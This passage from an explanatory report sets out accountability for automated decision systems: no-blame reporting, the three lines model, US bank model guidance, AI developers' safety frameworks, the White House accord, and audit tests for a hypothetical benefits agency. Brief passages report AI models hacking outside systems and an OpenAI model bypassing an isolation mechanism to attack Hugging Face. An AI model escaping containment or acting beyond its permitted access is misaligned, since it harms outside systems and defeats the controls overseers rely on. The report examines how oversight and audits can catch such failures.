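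Good candidates may also refuse a job that carries personal risk. The PRA heard concerns that cautious firms would keep appointing people who resembled their existing managers, but it found that the initial nervousness about the regime had faded. It surveyed people who had accepted these jobs, so it could not tell how many people had turned them down. Some refusals are useful because they reveal that a role carries blame without power. An employer can promise to pay an owner's legal costs for honest mistakes.

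The objection about concealment is the hardest to answer, because people who expect punishment may hide their mistakes, and then nobody can learn from them. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

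Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the regulator normally won't fine them or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed more than two million reports.

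Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) set up an independent board to review cyberattacks. The Act also limits how far information that companies give the board can be used as evidence against them.

The benefits agency could promise not to discipline staff who report their own honest mistakes within ten working days. The reports should go to someone outside debt recovery, so that a manager with a recovery target cannot suppress them. The promise should protect only the person who reports. The agency would still owe the claimant a refund, and an owner who received the report would still have to act on it.

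### Telling honest errors from ignored warnings

After a fault has hurt people, its warning signs look obvious, and investigators easily assume that someone must have ignored them. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which the investigator considers whether a competent colleague with the same information and workload might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person involved is unlikely to prevent the next error. The investigator should use records made at the time to establish what the person knew, whether they had the power to act, and what they did.

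The benefits agency could apply the test like this:

| What happened | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The head of data tests an update on 300 old claims, but too few involve four-week pay, and the test misses a new fault | Honest error | None, but the head of data improves the test |
| A caseworker with 7.5 minutes for each file misses a misread payslip | An error that the staffing made likely | None for the caseworker; the owner explains the staffing to the board |
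| The head of data uses the same 300 claims for the next update, and the same fault returns | Failure to take reasonable steps | A formal warning or reduced pay |
| The weekly audit finds 12 wrong flags, and the owner records no decision by the deadline | Ignored warning | Reduced pay, and removal as owner if it happens again |
| The owner leaves the audit result out of a report to the board | Concealment | Dismissal, and a ban where the law allows one |

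An owner who gets a warning can reasonably decide to keep the model running. Suppose they ask the head of data to investigate, have a second caseworker approve every debt in the meantime, and record the reasons for their decision. If the model turns out to be worse than they thought, they misjudged it but did not ignore the warning.

The penalty should also not depend much on luck. Two owners who ignore the same kind of warning take the same risk, even if one fault harms two claimants and the other harms 200. The number of people harmed should determine how much compensation the agency pays. The board can discipline an owner for a missed deadline before anyone is harmed, even if the model was working properly all along.

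## Checking independently that the arrangements work

The benefits agency's board can discipline an owner who misses a deadline only if it finds out. Most of what the board knows about the model comes from the head of debt recovery, who owns the model and has a target for money recovered. A caseworker in the same department audits 100 flags each week. Both may be honest, but the board cannot know that unless someone outside the department checks.

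### The three lines model

Banks and many other large organisations divide the work of managing and checking risk among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version, the "Three Lines Model", in 2020. The people who run a system manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk team helps to set limits, and it challenges how the first group applies them. Internal auditors test whether both groups do their jobs, and report to the board so that no manager can suppress their findings.

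| Group | In the benefits agency | Job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who run the system | The head of debt recovery, the head of data and the caseworkers | Use the model, count wrong flags and act on the count | The board, through the owner |
| Risk team | Two or three specialists outside debt recovery | Recommend limits such as the 5% tolerance, test new versions and re-check some audited files | The chief executive, with direct access to the board |
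| Internal audit | The agency's auditors | Test whether the owner and the risk team do what they have promised | The board |

The risk team could re-examine ten of the 100 files in each weekly audit, which would take a little over three hours. If the team kept finding errors the caseworker had missed, the agency would know that its weekly count was too low and its triggers were going off too late.

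In 2013, after a series of banking scandals, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The commission also recommended the regime that now makes senior managers personally accountable for their own areas, which gives them less reason to assume that the risk team will catch any mistakes.

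A small agency may not be able to afford a risk team and its own auditors. It could borrow a reviewer from another agency for a few weeks a year, and offer one in return. Most importantly, at least one person who checks the model should not depend on its owner for pay or promotion.

### Effective challenge

US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review that can lead to changes. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for reviewers with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get the model changed.

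At JPMorgan Chase, a formally independent review group approved a model that understated the risk of the bank's trades. In 2012 the bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. That January, the unit making the bets had switched to the new model, which roughly halved its measured risk. The bank's own investigation later found that staff ran the model on spreadsheets, copying and pasting the data by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the unit and may have overlooked flaws as a result.

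People who raise concerns inside an AI company can also lack standing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people who gave the warnings had the expertise to see a danger but lacked the influence to make the company deal with it.

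The benefits agency can give its risk team influence by letting it block a new version of the model until the owner has answered the team's objections in writing. If the team and the owner still disagree, the board decides. An auditor can then ask what the risk team has changed in the past year. If the team reviewed six versions and changed nothing, the versions may not have needed changes, but the auditor should read the reviews to find out.

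### The new US guidance on bank models

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which many people outside banking also used as a template for governing AI. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew several related documents, including a handbook for its examiners, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

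SR 26-2 puts more weight on materiality, or how much a model matters to the bank, which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Material models need rigorous oversight, but a bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval.

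The benefits agency could use the same idea to focus its effort, but it should rate a model by the harm it could do to claimants as well as by the money involved. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. By that definition, the agency's model is material because it produces $18 million in alleged debts a year. A model that delayed 50 people's emergency payments would look trivial, though the delay could leave them without food.

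The regulators also put less weight on reviewers' place in the organisation. In SR 11-7, they wanted people who neither built nor used a model to do most of the validation, which means testing whether the model performs as it should. They now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". The JPMorgan case supports them, since a separate review group did not protect the bank. But an outsider can check in five minutes whether reviewers work for the model's owner, while judging the rigour of their work takes days. An organisation that relaxes the separation should therefore expect its auditors to do more work.

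SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This flexibility spares banks unnecessary paperwork, but a bank's risk team can no longer win an argument by pointing out that a regulator will object.

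The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules, so the averaging behind Robodebt would not count as a model. If the benefits agency were a bank and bought the software built on a language model, SR 26-2 would cover the program that scores claims but not the language model that reads pay records, which is where the Friday update went wrong. The regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to guide how they control the excluded tools. In April they planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

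The advice on vendor models is the most useful part for an agency that buys its software. Even if a supplier keeps its code and data secret, the bank has to validate the product, using its own staff or an outside expert. It should learn how the model works, what data the supplier developed it on and how well it performs. It should then keep comparing the model's outputs with what happened, and document and justify any changes made to suit its own business. For the benefits agency, this means comparing the flags with what caseworkers find in the pay records, and recording why it chose the score that triggers a flag. Many employers have no procedures for evaluating AI vendors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) cites a survey of more than 300 US executives, lawyers and personnel staff in which only 45% of employers had them.

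### What AI developers have put in writing

Developers of the most advanced AI have published safety frameworks, but few describe anything like the three lines. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of the frameworks in December 2025. The median overall score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A score of 0% on any of the 65 criteria meant that the framework did not mention that practice.

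The frameworks were weak on assigning risk owners and checking their work. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on involving internal audit.

These gaps should be among the easiest to fill, because every company knows how to appoint a risk executive, while there may be no known way yet to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that adopted the best provision any competitor had published on each point would have scored 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would have produced a score of only 39%.

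The scores measure documents, not conduct, so a company whose framework never mentions its excellent risk executive would score 0% on that criterion. A company can also promise more than it does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The criteria also cover whether a company promises an audit, not whether the auditor is good. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

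Some of the scores are now out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic justified the substantial changes mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down.

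In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks but similar weaknesses. Five leading developers had published or updated their frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies in the index earned better than a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also grades research and past harms, so its grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages.

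It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess this, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

### New demands on developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks:

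- **Oversight:** for example, a committee of the board supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** executives such as the head of research or the head of products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** someone such as a chief risk officer helps the owners and watches the risks. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the rest works.

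This is the three lines model with a board above it. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, so assigning responsibilities vaguely could get them into trouble with the regulator.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a similar structure in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*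 (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave | Announce a timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

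The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January who each company's auditor is. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The wording on the board committee is also weak. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

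Critics object that the companies wrote the principles and will choose their own auditors. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, asked, "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made independent board committees responsible for hiring those firms and created a public body to inspect them. Audits of AI developers have no such inspector and no common standard. The startup AIUC published a framework for AI audits in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), but the accord does not require anyone to use it.

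The auditors will be most useful if they test the controls themselves. Deutscher notes that leading developers already had many of the controls in the accord, and that the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. An auditor who only confirmed that the mechanism existed would have passed OpenAI.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement starts in 2028, which gives developers and auditors more than a year to agree on what an audit should include.

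### Compliance on paper

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how little a legal duty to get an audit can achieve. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity, but the law does not define a failing result.

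Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because they may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. The researchers called the result "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell a law-abiding employer from one that ignores the law.

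Test calls and repeated checks by state auditors revealed far more about the city's enforcement than its count of complaints did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, which is not surprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 employers and found one breach of the law, but the auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches.

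US federal agencies also decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact, as M-25-21 requires. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) examined four agencies' compliance plans and found large differences. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, did not disclose whether they had waived any safeguards. The Department of Labor expected to grant no waivers and had a form for assessing AI uses, but did not appear to publish completed assessments. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedures.

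Langevin wrote about three weeks before the deadline for agencies to follow the memorandum's practices, so some of these gaps may have closed since. But they have missed such deadlines before. A 2023 study she cites found that fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies could be verified as completed, and nearly half of agencies had not published their required list of AI uses. Some agencies may have done the work without leaving public evidence. Langevin attributes much of the problem to a lack of skilled staff. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, and the government cut several of its digital teams.

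The pattern extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared to set up institutions but weaker at verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Checking what companies do takes more sustained work than announcing a new institute.

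### An audit in five tests

An auditor can avoid rewarding mere paperwork by starting from what the organisation has actually done, and then making it do something while the auditor watches. This takes five tests:

1. **Pick past decisions.** The auditor chooses them at random from the system's own log. If staff choose, they will naturally pick tidy files. The auditor then asks for everything the organisation needed to reach each decision and correct it later.
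2. **Trace the owner.** For the date of each decision, the auditor finds out who could have stopped the system. The register should match other evidence, such as signed decisions and the settings that determine whose order the engineers will follow.
3. **Rehearse a stop.** Someone with stop authority uses it without warning the staff who must carry out the order. If stopping the live system could hurt people, as with software that pays benefits, the auditor should use a copy.
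4. **Plant a known error.** The auditor inserts a fault with a known cause and follows it through the organisation. The test covers whether anyone notices, whether they tell the right person, and whether that person finds the other cases.
5. **Time the response.** The auditor records when the evidence of a problem existed, when someone noticed it, when the owner heard, when the owner decided and when the decision took effect. The organisation may be quick at one stage and very slow at another.

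The auditor should set the pass marks with the board before the test. Otherwise, managers can argue afterwards that taking six hours to stop the system was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Pass marks for the benefits agency

The agency's internal auditors could run these tests once a year, and again within three months of a change of owner or supplier.

| Test | What the auditors do | Pass mark |
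|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Draw 30 flags at random from the past year | Staff produce every complete record within two working days, and each caseworker recorded a conclusion before any letter went out |
| Owner | Check who owned the model on each of those 30 dates, and phone the current owner and deputy without warning | The register and signed decisions agree every time, and one of the two people answers within an hour |
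| Stop | Have the deputy order a stop on a day when the owner is away | New debt letters stop within an hour and new flags by the end of the day, and caseworkers select claims by hand the next morning |
| Planted error | Insert ten wrong flags that all treat four weeks' pay as two weeks' pay | Caseworkers reject at least eight and report the shared cause by the end of the next working day, and the head of data finds all ten within five working days |
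| Response times | Examine every trigger that went off in the past year | The owner recorded a decision within the deadline, or the default action took effect without one |

A random sample of 30 files is enough to reveal a widespread problem with records. If one record in ten were incomplete, the sample would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only one in 50 were incomplete, the sample would miss the problem more than half the time. The agency could accept that risk for missing timestamps but not for missing letters, so it should also have a program search the whole log for flags without a letter.

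Rehearsing the stop does little harm. A day without the model delays the discovery of about 46 real debts worth $68,000, but the agency can still find them later. The auditors learn whether the head of data will follow the deputy's order. If the head of data phones the owner, who is on holiday, to ask permission, the deputy does not have the powers described in the register.

The planted files need more preparation. The auditors can copy old claims, change the names and alter the income that the software appears to have read. They should stop letters from going out for those ten reference numbers, in case a caseworker approves one. Someone outside debt recovery also has to subtract the files from the weekly counts. Otherwise, caseworkers could reject 22 flags in a week, made up of 12 ordinary wrong flags and the ten planted ones, and two more would reach the trigger of 24 and suspend a model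 that was working normally.

A team that catches 90% of errors would reject at least eight of the ten planted flags 93% of the time, while a team that catches 60% would do so only 17% of the time. These figures assume that caseworkers catch or miss each file independently, which is optimistic when all ten contain the same mistake. The agency's monthly test cases are therefore a better measure of how well caseworkers detect errors, while the auditors' files are more useful for testing what happens after the caseworkers' review. When the head of data searches the logs for misread four-week pay records, the results should include the planted files that caseworkers missed.

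Suppose the auditors reviewing response times find that a weekly audit counted 11 wrong flags on a Thursday. The owner had until the end of Friday to record a decision but took until Tuesday evening. If the letter software began holding new letters on Friday evening, the owner's delay did not put claimants at risk. If it did not, the agency could have sent letters about the 96 claims flagged on Monday and Tuesday, when it should have sent none. The auditors would then report both failures to the board, because repairing the software would not explain why the owner was late.

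A failed test should lead to a repair date and a second test. The agency can take a month to fix a few missing records. But if a rehearsal fails to stop the model, the agency should not use the model until a second rehearsal succeeds, because every other safeguard depends on someone being able to switch it off.

The agency should send the results to the ombudsman as well as the board, and publish the pass marks with a summary of which tests it failed. Publishing the details of the planted error would teach staff what to look for, so the auditors should keep those private and choose a different error each year.
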